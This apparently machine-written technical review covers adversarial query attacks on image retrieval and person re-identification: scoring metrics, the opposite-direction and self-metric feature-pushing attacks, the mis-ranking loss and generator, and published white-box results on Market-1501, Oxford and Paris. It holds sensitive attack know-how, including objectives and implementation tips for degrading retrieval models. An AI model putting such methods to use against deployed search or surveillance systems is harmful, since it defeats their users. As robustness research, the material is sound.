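# Ranking-based adversarial queries in image retrieval and how well they transfer to new galleries, datasets and models

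## How retrieval is scored and what a perturbed query changes

An image retrieval system takes a picture, called the query, and searches a stored collection, called the gallery, for pictures that show the same thing. Research on attacking retrieval mostly concerns two versions of this task. In landmark retrieval, the query shows a building, and the system should return other photographs of it. In person re-identification (re-ID), the query shows a pedestrian seen by one camera, and the system should find the same person in images from other cameras.

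Current retrieval systems use neural networks. Someone who can compute how a network's output depends on each pixel can change that output greatly by altering an image so slightly that a person hardly notices. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. In retrieval, an adversarial query is a query image altered in this way to push the correct gallery images down the ranking.

### From image to ranked list

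A network called the backbone converts the query into a vector called the embedding. The same network has already computed an embedding for every gallery image. The system measures the distance from the query's embedding to each of these and sorts the gallery from closest to farthest. In *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) use ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, as the backbone and take the 2,048 numbers from just before its classification layer as the embedding.

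Papers measure closeness differently. Zheng and colleagues use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses Euclidean distance. If the system first scales all vectors to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two measures rank images in the same order.

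Perturbing a query moves its embedding in this space but leaves the gallery embeddings in place. The ranking gets worse only if the move brings a wrong image closer to the query than a right one, and whether that happens depends on which wrong images the gallery contains. The same perturbed query could therefore do much more damage in a crowded gallery than in a sparse one.

### Rank-1, average precision and drop rate

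The simplest score, rank-1 (also written Recall@1), is the share of queries whose first result is a correct match. Recall@10 is the share with a correct match in the first ten results. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the whole ranked list. It is the mean, over all queries, of average precision (AP), which is easiest to see in an example.

Suppose a gallery of ten images contains three correct matches, and the system puts them at ranks 1, 2 and 4. At each correct match, the share of the list so far that is correct is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The average precision (AP) is the mean of these shares, 0.917. If a perturbed query moves the same three images to ranks 5, 8 and 10, the shares become 1/5, 2/8 and 3/10, and the AP falls to 0.25. Rank-1 falls from 1 to 0 because the top result is no longer a correct match.

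Li and colleagues express such a fall as a drop rate: the clean score minus the attacked score, divided by the clean score. Here that is (0.917 − 0.25) / 0.917, or about 73%. (Papers also summarise drop rates over several models or datasets as a "mean drop rate", and they do not all compute it the same way.)

Rank-1 alone can make an attack look more effective than it is. If a single wrong image enters at the top and the three matches move to ranks 2, 3 and 5, Rank-1 again falls from 1 to 0. But AP drops only 36%, to 0.589, and the second result still shows the right person. Li and colleagues therefore argue that an attack on retrieval has to push the correct images down the list, not just spoil the top result.

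The lowest possible AP depends on the size of the gallery, so drop rates from galleries of very different sizes are not directly comparable. In a gallery of ten images, three matches can rank no lower than 8, 9 and 10, which still gives an AP of 0.216. No attack on the example query could therefore exceed a drop rate of about 76%, so the 73% above is close to total failure. If the same three matches were at the very bottom of a gallery of a thousand images, the AP would be 0.002, a drop of more than 99%.

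The scores also depend on how the evaluation script computes AP. Zheng and colleagues describe AP as the area under the precision-recall curve, which a script can measure in more than one way. A script that joins the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.903 and 0.186 for the two rankings in the example, and a drop rate of 79% instead of 73%. This difference is harmless as long as the same script computes both scores, but it can mislead a tester who compares a new attacked score with a published clean score from a different script.

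### Budget, gradient steps and access

An attacker first sets a budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Zheng and colleagues tried budgets of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16. *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses 16 by default, which is about 6% of the scale.

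Next comes an objective J, a number that the attacker computes from the network's output and wants to make small. Backpropagation, the procedure that engineers use to train networks, yields the gradient of J: for each pixel, which way J moves when the pixel gets a little brighter. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, in repeated small steps:

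X′ ← Clip( X′ − α · sign(∇J(X′)) )

The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α. Zheng and colleagues set α to 1 and take ten steps for a budget of 8, or twenty for a budget of 16. An older and cruder variant, the fast-gradient sign method, takes one step of size ε.

After each step, the clipping operation pulls any pixel that has strayed back into the allowed range, which it computes from the original image X:

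Clip(X′) = min( 255, X + ε, max( 0, X − ε, X′ ) )

The total change to a pixel never exceeds ε, however many steps the attacker takes. If ε is 16, a pixel that starts at 250 can end anywhere between 234 and 255, the maximum pixel value.

All of this requires the gradient, and therefore access to the network. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) gives the usual definitions, in which a white-box attacker has full access to the target model, including its architecture, parameters and gradients, and a black-box attacker has limited access or none. A black-box attacker can still craft the perturbation on another network, the surrogate model, and submit the result to the target model. This is called a transfer attack. It can work because perturbations optimised against one model can often deceive others (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness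 against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, 2025).

Papers define "black-box" differently. For Wang and colleagues, a black-box attacker lacks access to both the target model and its training data, whereas the 2025 definition concerns only the model. Li and colleagues use "transfer" for a change of either model or dataset. Judging a transfer result therefore requires checking separately whether the surrogate and the target share a backbone and whether they share training data.

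An attacker might also tamper with the gallery. Zheng and colleagues set this aside because a gallery can hold millions of images, while perturbing a single query takes little computation. They also found that adversarial queries alone fool the system, even when the attacker knows nothing about the gallery. All the attacks described below change only the query.

### The missing label

J was easy to choose for most early attacks because they targeted classifiers. A classifier sorts images into a fixed set of classes, the same ones at test time as in training, so the attacker can lower the score of the correct class.

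Retrieval is an open-set task, meaning that the people or landmarks in the test queries did not appear in training. In the standard split of Market-1501, a re-ID benchmark, the network is trained on 751 people and tested on 750 others. For CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs, Zheng and colleagues train on 100 species and test on the remaining 100. According to *Attention-Based Query Expansion Learning* (2020), the SfM-120k training and validation data contain none of the Oxford and Paris landmarks used in the usual tests. For re-ID, the practical reason is that there is no limit to the people a camera may capture, according to Wang and colleagues.

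A retrieval network often keeps a classification layer from its training, but none of that layer's classes corresponds to the person in the query, so an attack on class labels has no correct label to target. The common workaround is a pseudo-label, the training class to which the network gives the highest probability. Pushing the query away from that class moves it away from a different person who looks similar. Zheng and colleagues also object that the ranking uses the embedding, not the classification layer, and a label attack changes the embedding only as a side effect.

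The side effect is real, however. The layer computes its scores as p = Wf + b, where f is the embedding and W and b are fixed, so the scores cannot change unless f does. And the measured damage is large. Zheng and colleagues ran the basic iterative method, a label attack that takes small signed steps, with a budget of 8:

| Test set | Rank-1, clean | Rank-1, attacked | Drop rate | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Drop rate |
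|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 88.56% | 28.12% | 68% | 70.28% | 18.60% | 74% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 44.53% | 13.50% | 70% | 19.51% | 7.57% | 61% |

In the rank-1 columns, the attack lowers the pedestrian model's score by 60 points and the bird model's by 31, but both lose about the same fraction of their original score. The drop rate measures this relative loss.

With a perturbation budget of 16 on Market-1501, the strongest of the three label attacks that Zheng and colleagues tried lowered rank-1 accuracy to 4.87%, but 14.31% of queries still had a correct match in the top ten. Their own opposite-direction attack, which works on the embedding and needs no label, lowered both figures further at the same budget. These white-box results suggest that the open-set objection to label attacks is mainly about efficiency. Label attacks work on retrieval, but they perturb the query in a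 direction that is only roughly right.

Pseudo-labels are still used. Li and colleagues' baseline clusters images and treats each image's cluster number as its label. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) describes an attack built for classifiers, and its re-ID experiment uses predicted labels in place of true ones.

### The datasets

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few public datasets. In re-ID, a "box" is a rectangular image of one person, cropped from a camera frame.

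| Dataset | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford5k, Paris6k | Landmarks | 5,063 and 6,392 images; 55 queries each |
| ROxford, RParis | The same landmarks, relabelled | 4,993 and 6,322 images; 70 queries each |
| SfM-30k, SfM-120k | Landmarks, for training | Drawn from 7.4 million Flickr images |
| Market-1501 | Pedestrians, six cameras | 1,501 people; 32,668 boxes |
| DukeMTMC (re-ID version) | Pedestrians, eight cameras | 16,522 boxes of 702 people for training; 17,661 boxes for testing |
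| CUHK03 | Pedestrians | 1,467 people; 28,192 boxes |
| MSMT17 | Pedestrians, 15 cameras, indoors and outdoors | 4,101 people; 126,441 boxes |
| VIPeR | Pedestrians, two cameras | 632 people; 1,264 images |
| CUB-200-2011 | Birds | 200 species; 11,788 images |

James Philbin and colleagues collected the Oxford and Paris photographs in 2007 and 2008 by searching Flickr for the names of famous landmarks (*Towards Content-based Pixel Retrieval in Revisited Oxford and Paris*, 2023). Each set has eleven landmarks with five queries apiece. A decade later, the best methods scored almost perfectly on both sets, and the labels contained errors. Radenović, Iscen and colleagues therefore had five annotators relabel everything, added 15 harder queries to each set, and removed the queries' source images from the gallery (*Revisiting Oxford and Paris*, 2018).

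The revised sets, ROxford and RParis, have three protocols. Easy counts only the easy matches as correct, Hard counts only the hard ones, and Medium counts both. The evaluation skips images that a protocol leaves out, as if they were not in the gallery. One ranked list produces three mAP values and three drop rates, so a figure for "ROxford" is hard to interpret without knowing the protocol.

Radenović and colleagues also supply about a million distractors, irrelevant images that a tester can add to either gallery. They chose images that retrieval methods most often ranked above correct matches. The composition of a gallery affects the score even when the queries are unperturbed. One ResNet-101 model had an mAP of 33.9 on ROxford Medium with these distractors added, compared with 37.6 with a million random ones.

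Li and colleagues crafted their perturbations on images from SfM-30k, against models trained on SfM-120k, and tested them on Oxford and Paris.

For re-ID, the number of correct matches per query matters. *Scalable Person Re-Identification* (2015) proposed mAP for the field and introduced Market-1501, which has several correct matches for each person. VIPeR has two images of each person, so a query has one correct match and its AP is one divided by that match's rank. CUHK03 versions need care because published counts differ. The table uses the counts from Wang and colleagues, while a comparison on Zheng Lab's Market-1501 page lists 1,360 people and 13,164 boxes.

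DukeMTMC has a more serious problem. Researchers at Duke University filmed around 2,000 people on campus in March 2014. The university's review board had approved an indoor study with data shared only on request, but the researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website, as a university spokesman confirmed to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle (*A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces*, 2019). Duke took the site down on April 25, 2019, and said it had no plans to reopen it.

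Copies of DukeMTMC stayed in circulation, mostly as derivatives such as the re-ID version. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined a fifth of the papers that cite DukeMTMC or its derivatives and counted 73 uses in papers from 2020. The attack by Wang and colleagues, also from 2020, uses the dataset too. Published results on DukeMTMC are still evidence about how attacks transfer, but new tests can use MSMT17 instead, which has more people, more cameras and more varied scenes.

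## Pushing the query away from its clean embedding

A feature-pushing objective needs no labels, only the query image and one model. The attacker changes the image's pixels to move its embedding as far as possible from where it started. Zheng and colleagues proposed an early version, the Opposite-Direction Feature Attack (ODFA), in 2018. The journal version, *U-Turn* (Zheng, Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), tests ODFA on five retrieval datasets and extends it to systems that process each query at several sizes.

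### The opposite-direction loss

Let u be the clean query's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let v be the perturbed query's embedding, scaled in the same way. ODFA minimises

J = ‖v + u‖²

The sum is zero only if v = −u, so the loss draws v towards the point directly opposite u. Because both vectors have length 1, multiplying out the square gives

J = ‖v‖² + ‖u‖² + 2 u·v = 2 + 2 cos(u, v)

J is 4 at the clean image and would be 0 at the opposite point, so minimising it is the same as minimising the cosine similarity between the perturbed query and the clean one.

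The attack uses the loop of small signed steps and clipping described above, with a step size of 1. (The formula in the 2018 paper adds each step to the original image X, when it should add it to the image from the previous step. Taken literally, it would never move a pixel by more than 1, which cannot be how the authors got their results.)

Attacks on class scores push the embedding in directions set by the training classes, whereas ODFA takes its direction from the query itself. The classification layer holds one weight vector for each training class. An attack can lower the score of the most likely class, which pushes the embedding away from that class's vector, or raise the score of the least likely class, which pulls the embedding towards that class's vector. Zheng and colleagues add that the least-likely-class attack doesn't explicitly lower the top score, so the true matches may stay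 near the top of the list.

### Other ways to write the same push

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, minimise

u·v + λ‖X′ − X‖²

where X is the clean image and X′ the perturbed one. One use they mention is benign: people could alter their own photographs so that a search engine cannot index them. They remark that nobody had yet addressed exactly this formulation, but the expansion above shows that its first term is ODFA's loss up to a constant and a factor of 2. The real difference is in the second term. ODFA has a fixed budget, whereas here the weight λ trades the size of the perturbation against its effect, so no pixel has a set limit and the results do not line up with those for a given ε. The experiments in the paper concern a different goal, which is to make a query retrieve the results of some other, hidden picture.

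Another option is to maximise the distance between the embeddings of the clean and altered queries. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, start from this objective, using Euclidean or cosine distance and limiting the change to each pixel. They then train a second network, the generator, to perturb any query in a single pass. They think maximising distance alone would visibly alter the images, because a pixel limit restricts the size of the changes but not how they look. They therefore add a penalty on the overall change to the image and a discriminator, a network that tries to tell altered images from real ones. Their final loss also involves the query's neighbours.

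For embeddings of length 1, maximising Euclidean distance is again the same as minimising cosine similarity. If the embeddings are not scaled to length 1, the attack can increase Euclidean distance by making the vector longer without changing its direction, which has no effect on a ranking by cosine similarity. An attack should therefore use the distance that the target system ranks by.

### Why the attack needs no gallery

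Suppose the attack succeeds completely, so that v = −u. For any gallery image with scaled embedding g, the similarity to the query changes from u·g to

v·g = −u·g

Every similarity changes sign, so the ranking reverses and the image that ranked first now ranks last. Zheng and colleagues write this step out for the true matches, but it holds for any image g, whatever other images are present. The attacker could therefore reverse the ranking of a gallery without having seen any of it.

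In the ten-image gallery used earlier to explain average precision, the matches at ranks 1, 2 and 4 would move to ranks 10, 9 and 7. The AP would fall from 0.917 to 0.222, just above the lowest possible value of 0.216. (It is not quite the minimum because the wrong image that was third is now eighth, below one of the matches.)

This argument holds for one model only, because the point −u lies in the surrogate model's embedding space and a different network will map the same pixels somewhere else. Zheng and colleagues found experimentally that their queries also harm a DenseNet-121, but the reversal argument gives no reason to expect this. It does give reason to expect that the attack should still work when the gallery changes and the model stays the same, assuming that the attack reaches −u.

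### Why the opposite point is out of reach

On the network that Zheng and colleagues attacked, the perturbed image's embedding cannot reach −u. They do not discuss this, but it follows from the architecture. The last block of ResNet-50 ends in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. The pooling layer then averages the results over all positions in the image. All 2,048 entries of the embedding are therefore zero or positive for both clean and perturbed images, while −u has no positive entries.

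The dot product of two vectors without negative entries cannot be negative, so the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed queries can at best reach 0, and J can at best reach 2. If every entry of u is above zero, the lowest possible cosine is the smallest entry of u, reached when v has all its weight on that entry. But the smallest of 2,048 entries in a vector of length 1 is at most 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so this hardly matters. In practice the limit is a right angle, half of the 180° turn that would optimize the loss.

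A query pushed to a right angle from its clean embedding can still produce a good ranking. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, analyse pushing attacks with the triangle inequality, which also applies here. Suppose a true match has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the clean query, which is a distance of 0.63. The perturbed query is 1.41 away from the clean one, so the match is now at least 1.41 − 0.63 = 0.78 from the query, farther than before. It will still rank first if every wrong image is farther away than it is. Bouniot and colleagues note more generally that pushing may move the embedding in a direction where no other person's images lie, and it then has to travel farther before the ranking changes.

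So the gallery matters after all, and a result from one gallery is only a guide to the next.

The sign argument does not cover every system. Many landmark systems apply whitening after pooling, a step that subtracts a mean from the embedding, rescales it and brings it back to length 1. Whitened embeddings can have negative entries, so a cosine below 0 is possible. The landmark code for ODFA, published on GitHub by layumi (2019) as *CNN Image Retrieval in PyTorch*, attacks systems of this kind:

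| Model | Oxford5k mAP, clean | Attacked | Paris6k mAP, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, one query size | 86.24% | 0.80% | 90.66% | 3.00% |
| ResNet-101, three query sizes | 88.2% | 2.24% | 92.5% | 4.78% |
| VGG16, one query size | 85.24% | 0.64% | 86.28% | 1.85% |

Processing the query at three sizes reduces the damage slightly, but the system still loses about 95% or more of its mAP. The project's description doesn't give the perturbation budget for these runs, so it is unclear how visible the changes are.

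### White-box results on people and birds

For re-ID and birds, Zheng and colleagues report 2018 results on undefended ResNet-50 models at five budgets. The table gives rank-1 accuracy under ODFA and under the most damaging of the three class-score attacks at each budget.

| Test set and attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, ODFA | 88.56% | 82.54% | 53.59% | 11.02% | 2.64% | 0.68% |
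| Market-1501, best class-score attack | 88.56% | 81.06% | 61.19% | 28.12% | 11.73% | 4.87% |
| CUB-200-2011, ODFA | 44.53% | 39.26% | 26.18% | 7.95% | 2.97% | 1.81% |
| CUB-200-2011, best class-score attack | 44.53% | 37.61% | 26.49% | 13.50% | 9.91% | 8.74% |

(For Market-1501 at a budget of 16, the main text of the paper gives 0.62% and the appendix 0.68%.)

At a budget of 2, ODFA is slightly weaker than the best class-score attack on both datasets. At 4, it is clearly stronger on Market-1501 and about equal on CUB-200-2011. The gap on Market-1501 is widest in the middle of the range. At a budget of 8, ODFA removes 88% of the model's rank-1 score, compared with 68% for the best class-score attack. At 16, every attack in the comparison makes the first result wrong for most queries, but the attacks still differ in their effect on lower-ranked results. On CUB-200-2011, 31.79% of queries still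 have a correct match in the top ten under the best class-score attack, compared with 8.76% under ODFA.

The perturbed queries are nearly useless for search, but they do not reverse the ranking. A reversed ranking would almost never put a correct match first, and these queries still do so slightly more often than chance. The Market-1501 gallery has 19,732 images of 750 people, or about 26 per person, so a random order would put a correct match first for roughly 0.13% of queries. Under ODFA at its largest budget, the figure is 0.68%. For the birds, with about 59 test images per species, a random order would give about 1%, compared with 1.81% under ODFA.

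### Why the advantage disappears on CIFAR-10

Zheng and colleagues also tried ODFA on ordinary classification, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The clean model, a 20-layer ResNet, gives the correct class the highest score for 93.14% of images (top-1 accuracy) and one of the five highest scores for 99.76% (top-5 accuracy).

| Attack | Top-1, ε = 4 | Top-1, ε = 8 | Top-1, ε = 16 | Top-5, ε = 4 | Top-5, ε = 8 | Top-5, ε = 16 |
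|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODFA | 27.58% | 1.81% | 0.06% | 53.55% | 12.62% | 0.76% |
| Basic iterative method | 4.98% | 4.74% | 4.74% | 52.14% | 29.00% | 21.47% |
| Least-likely class | 8.41% | 0.13% | 0.03% | 80.20% | 57.24% | 45.58% |

ODFA needs a larger budget than the class-score attacks to lower top-1 accuracy by the same amount. One reason is that the open-set problem is gone. The correct class is one of the ten the layer was trained on, so an attack on its score goes in a sensible direction. The ODFA paper adds that ODFA lowers the score of the correct class without raising that of any particular rival. An image that starts with a high score for the correct class therefore keeps its label until that score falls below the highest of the other nine, whereas the least-likely-class attack raises the score of a specific replacement from the first step.

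Top-5 accuracy shows the opposite pattern. The class scores are roughly Wf, where f is the embedding, so moving f towards −f moves the scores towards −Wf, where the highest-scoring class would have the lowest score. The embedding cannot reach −f in this network either, but at a budget of 16 it moves far enough to put the correct class in the bottom half of the list for more than 99% of images. A second classifier, WideResNet-28, showed the same pattern at that budget, with a top-1 accuracy of 0.34% under ODFA and 0.09% under the least-likely-class attack, and a top-5 accuracy of 1.29% and 16.25% respectively.

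This probably also explains why ODFA loses so little in retrieval by not choosing a specific wrong match to move the query toward. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes that could overtake the correct one, whereas Market-1501 has thousands of wrong images, some of which are likely to be near the query's embedding wherever it moves. In a small or sparse gallery, ODFA might perform more like it does on CIFAR-10.

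### The zero gradient at the start

There is a problem with starting the attack from the clean image, as the 2018 paper does. Write f for the perturbed query's embedding before scaling, so that v = f/‖f‖. The gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to f is

∇cos(u, v) = (u − cos(u, v) · v) / ‖f‖

At the clean image, v = u and the cosine is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient, (u − u)/‖f‖, is zero. Backpropagation then gives a zero gradient at every pixel, and because the sign of zero is zero, the image never changes. Squared Euclidean distance has the same problem, because its gradient is proportional to the difference between the two embeddings.

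Zheng and colleagues give the first step as −4u rather than zero because they differentiate J as though v could change freely, ignoring that v is scaled to length 1. A step along −u only shortens the embedding, which does not affect cosine similarity.

ODFA did move the images, so something must have got it away from the starting point, where the gradient is zero. Rounding error may have been enough, because a long computer calculation seldom gives exactly zero, and the sign function turns even a billionth into a full step of 1. The first step would then be random noise, and the real attack would begin with the second. This would fit ODFA's poor results at a budget of 2, where its formula allows only two or three steps and one would be wasted. This explanation is a guess, though, and a short run could put ODFA at a disadvantage for other reasons.

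Tolias and colleagues also start their optimisation from the clean image. This causes no problem in their targeted experiments, because the target embedding belongs to another picture. But in the formula for pushing a query away from its own clean embedding, both terms have zero gradient at the clean image.

Bouniot and colleagues avoid the problem by first adding random noise of at most ε to each pixel. Their self-metric attack then takes signed steps that increase the distance between the noisy image's embedding and the clean one, clipping after every step. They note that the noise makes the computation possible. A 2020 blog post with the same title calls the clean image an artificial "pushing guide" because it stands in for the second photograph of the same person that other attacks push away from.

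If the distance is cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, v), this is exactly ODFA's objective with a different starting point. Bouniot and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 models with a budget of 5 and 15 steps. They trained one model to classify people and the other with a triplet loss, which directly teaches the network to place images of the same person close together. The table gives mAP on Market-1501:

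| Model | Ranking | Clean | ODFA | Self-metric attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Cosine | 77.53% | 75.65% | 0.26% |
| Classification | Euclidean | 76.02% | 43.73% | 2.34% |
| Triplet | Cosine | 67.22% | 63.02% | 0.05% |
| Triplet | Euclidean | 67.72% | 25.65% | 0.18% |

Under cosine ranking, ODFA has almost no effect, while the self-metric attack destroys the ranking. The pattern was the same on DukeMTMC. Since the two objectives agree, the 75-point gap on the classification model must come from the starting point or from how the code computes the gradient. An attack that mostly shortens the embedding would produce these numbers, because it would do some harm under Euclidean ranking, where length counts, and almost none under cosine ranking.

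The comparison therefore seems unfair to ODFA as Zheng and colleagues ran it. With a smaller budget of 4, also under cosine ranking, they reduced mAP on Market-1501 from 70.28% to 38.24%. They used a different model, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between a 46% loss and a 2% loss. The self-metric attack is still the better choice for a new test, because its random start is explicitly defined and it does not depend on an accidental effect of rounding.

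Its result on the triplet model also qualifies the limit on non-negative embeddings. Ordering the Market-1501 gallery at random would give an mAP of roughly 0.2%, and the mAP under attack is 0.05%, so the true matches must be close to the very bottom of the list. According to the paper, these embeddings also come straight from average pooling, so the perturbed query cannot reach the exact opposite point. The matches can still come last if nearly everything else in the gallery is closer to the query.

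The self-metric attack takes little compute. Attacking and evaluating all 3,368 Market-1501 queries took 250 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 80 seconds for the evaluation alone. It was also about as strong as an attack that pushes the query away from a second photograph of the same person, which left the classification model with an mAP of 0.21% under cosine ranking.

Both groups have released their code, as *A reID* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) and *adv reid* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020). With either implementation, it helps to print the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed embeddings after every step. It should fall well below 1 within a few steps. If it stays near 1, the attack has stalled, and a good score on the "attacked" queries is no evidence that the model is robust. With a random start, the perturbation also differs from run to run, so testers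 should fix the random seed or average over several runs.

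## Losses that attack the order of the results

A feature-pushing attack may move the query into an empty part of the feature space where its correct matches are still the closest images. An attacker who has other images can use them as references. The loss can then directly push the query closer to images of other people than to images of the same person.

### The mis-ranking loss

Wang and colleagues based their 2020 attack on the triplet loss used to train many re-ID networks. That loss falls to zero once images of the same person are closer together than images of different people by at least a set margin. The attack swaps the roles of same-person and different-person images in the loss.

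The loss works on a batch, a small set of labelled images with several pictures of each person. Let f be the embedding of a perturbed query, P the embeddings of the other images of that person, and N the embeddings of everyone else. The mis-ranking loss for this query is

L = max( 0, max‖f − n‖² − min‖f − p‖² + Δ )

where n runs over N, p runs over P, and Δ is the margin. The first distance belongs to the wrong image farthest from the query and the second to the right image nearest to it. These are the two images that a good model ranks most confidently. Wang and colleagues sum this loss over every image in the batch.

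In an example batch, two correct images are at squared distances of 0.2 and 0.5 from the query, two incorrect ones are at 0.9 and 1.6, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.7. The table shows this batch at successive stages of a hypothetical attack, with the average precision (AP) of the four-image ranking.

| Stage | Right images | Wrong images | Loss | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
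| Clean | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.9, 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| Halfway | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5, 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| End | 1.1, 1.3 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 0.42 |

At the halfway stage the first result is wrong, so rank-1 has fallen from 1 to 0, but most of the loss remains. The loss reaches zero only when the farthest wrong image is closer than the nearest right one by at least 0.3, so every wrong image in the batch ranks above every right one. The lowest possible AP for two matches among four images is 0.42. Minimizing the loss therefore disrupts the whole ranked list, not only the top result.

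It also avoids the zero gradient that stalls a feature-pushing attack at the clean image. While the loss is above zero and the reference images stay fixed, its gradient with respect to f is

2(f − n) − 2(f − p) = 2(p − n)

The query's own embedding cancels out. Each step moves f in the direction that leads from the nearest right image to the farthest wrong one, and this direction exists from the start. It changes only when a different image becomes the nearest or the farthest. (If the network scales its embeddings to length 1, only the part of this direction at right angles to f has any effect.)

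So only two reference images guide each query at any moment. *Beyond Universal Person Re-ID Attack* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2019) instead computes a single pattern for all queries, using a list-wise objective that disrupts the whole similarity ranking.

A loss of zero on one batch guarantees nothing about images outside it. Wang and colleagues use batches of 32 images, while the Market-1501 gallery holds 19,732, so the attack needs many different batches to cover the space a real gallery occupies.

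### Clean or perturbed references

In the formula above, only the query is perturbed. The paper's formula perturbs every image in the batch, including the references, and Wang and colleagues kept it that way in the conference version. Yet the caption of their overview figure pairs each perturbed image with clean ones, and at test time they perturb only the query. *Meta Generative Attack on Person Reidentification* (2023) reuses the loss and also writes all three images of the triplet as adversarial.

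Perturbing the references makes the attacker's task easier in training than in the test, because the attack can lower the training loss by changing the references as well as the query. In the test, the system's stored gallery stays fixed.

A second problem with the printed formula is that its minimum over images of the same person does not exclude the query itself. If every image carries its perturbation, the nearest "right image" is always the query, at a distance of zero. The loss for the example batch becomes 1.6 − 0 + 0.3 = 1.9, and it can never fall below the margin of 0.3. The term that pushes right images away also vanishes, leaving only the pull towards wrong ones.

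If the references are clean and include the query's own clean copy, that copy is the nearest correct image at the start. The loss therefore first pushes the query away from its own clean embedding, as a feature-pushing objective would. The result would be a mixture of the two kinds of attack.

Anyone who reuses an implementation should therefore check in the code whether the reference embeddings come from clean or perturbed images, and whether the search for the nearest correct image excludes the query. For a test that perturbs only queries, the natural choice is to use clean references and exclude the query's own copy.

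### A network that produces the perturbation

Wang and colleagues use the mis-ranking loss to train a generator based on ResNet-50, which perturbs each query in a single pass, as Zhao and colleagues' generator does. Training needs the gradients of the re-ID model, but the finished generator works without access to it. The loss would also work in the usual loop of small signed steps.

The generator is again trained to fool a discriminator, which here has three convolutional branches. One takes the full image, and the others take versions with a quarter and a sixteenth of its area. The discriminator groups feature maps of the same size from the three branches. Starting with the coarsest maps, it doubles their resolution, adds them to the next finer ones and passes the sum on, which combines large shapes with small details.

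Its final output is a map with one value for each pixel position, which the attack also uses to decide which pixels to change. A sampling step turns the values into probabilities, keeps the k most probable positions and sets the perturbation to zero everywhere else. At a budget of 16, the AlignedReID model's rank-1 accuracy is 1.4% when the attack changes every pixel of the queries, 39.3% when it changes half and 72.7% when it changes a quarter. Wang and colleagues also report 0.3% for a quarter of the pixels, but with stronger noise than the budget of 16 allows.

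To keep the changes inconspicuous, the training objective includes a perceptual term based on multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM). This measure compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images at several resolutions, and equals 1 if they are identical. The full objective is

L = L_GAN + L_class + ζ · L_rank + η · (1 − MS-SSIM)

L_GAN is the loss from training against the discriminator, L_rank is the mis-ranking loss, and ζ and η are weights. L_class is a misclassification loss. The ordinary version targets the least likely class. Wang and colleagues' version gives most of the weight to that class and spreads the rest evenly over the other wrong classes, so the image has more ways to be misclassified. Both versions need the classification layer from training.

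The discriminator makes a large difference at small budgets. At a budget of 10, the attack lowers AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy to 24.4%, compared with 53.3% when PatchGAN, a standard discriminator, replaces the multi-scale one. A gain from "the mis-ranking attack" may therefore come as much from the architecture as from the loss.

### How much the ranking loss contributes

Wang and colleagues trained generators with different losses to separate their effects in a white-box experiment on AlignedReID, a model that compares body parts as well as whole images. They attacked Market-1501 queries with a budget of 16. The last column gives the drop rate, computed from the mAP figures.

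| Loss | Rank-1 | Rank-10 | mAP | Drop in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.8% | 98.1% | 79.1% | – |
| Ordinary misclassification | 28.5% | 51.4% | 23.8% | 70% |
| Modified misclassification | 13.7% | 28.7% | 12.5% | 84% |
| Mis-ranking | 4.5% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 94% |
| Modified misclassification and mis-ranking | 1.4% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 97% |

The mis-ranking loss alone does much more damage than either misclassification loss alone. Adding the modified misclassification loss increases the damage further, which suggests that the class scores contain some information that the distances within a batch do not.

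The 28.5% is a poor guide to label attacks in general, though. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between the ordinary misclassification loss and the perceptual term. Zheng and colleagues' strongest label attack had no perceptual term and left a ResNet-50 with a rank-1 accuracy of 4.87% at the same budget, about the same as mis-ranking alone achieves here. The models differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that part of the gap in the table comes from how the losses behave in this particular generator. The experiment also doesn't include a generator trained with a feature-pushing loss, which would be the most useful comparison for choosing an objective.

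AlignedReID also happens to be a favourable case. Wang and colleagues compared their full attack with two baselines, the loop of small signed steps (known as projected gradient descent, or PGD) and GAP, an earlier generator. Rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 was as follows:

| Model | Clean | GAP | PGD | Full mis-ranking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE (ResNet-50) | 83.1% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
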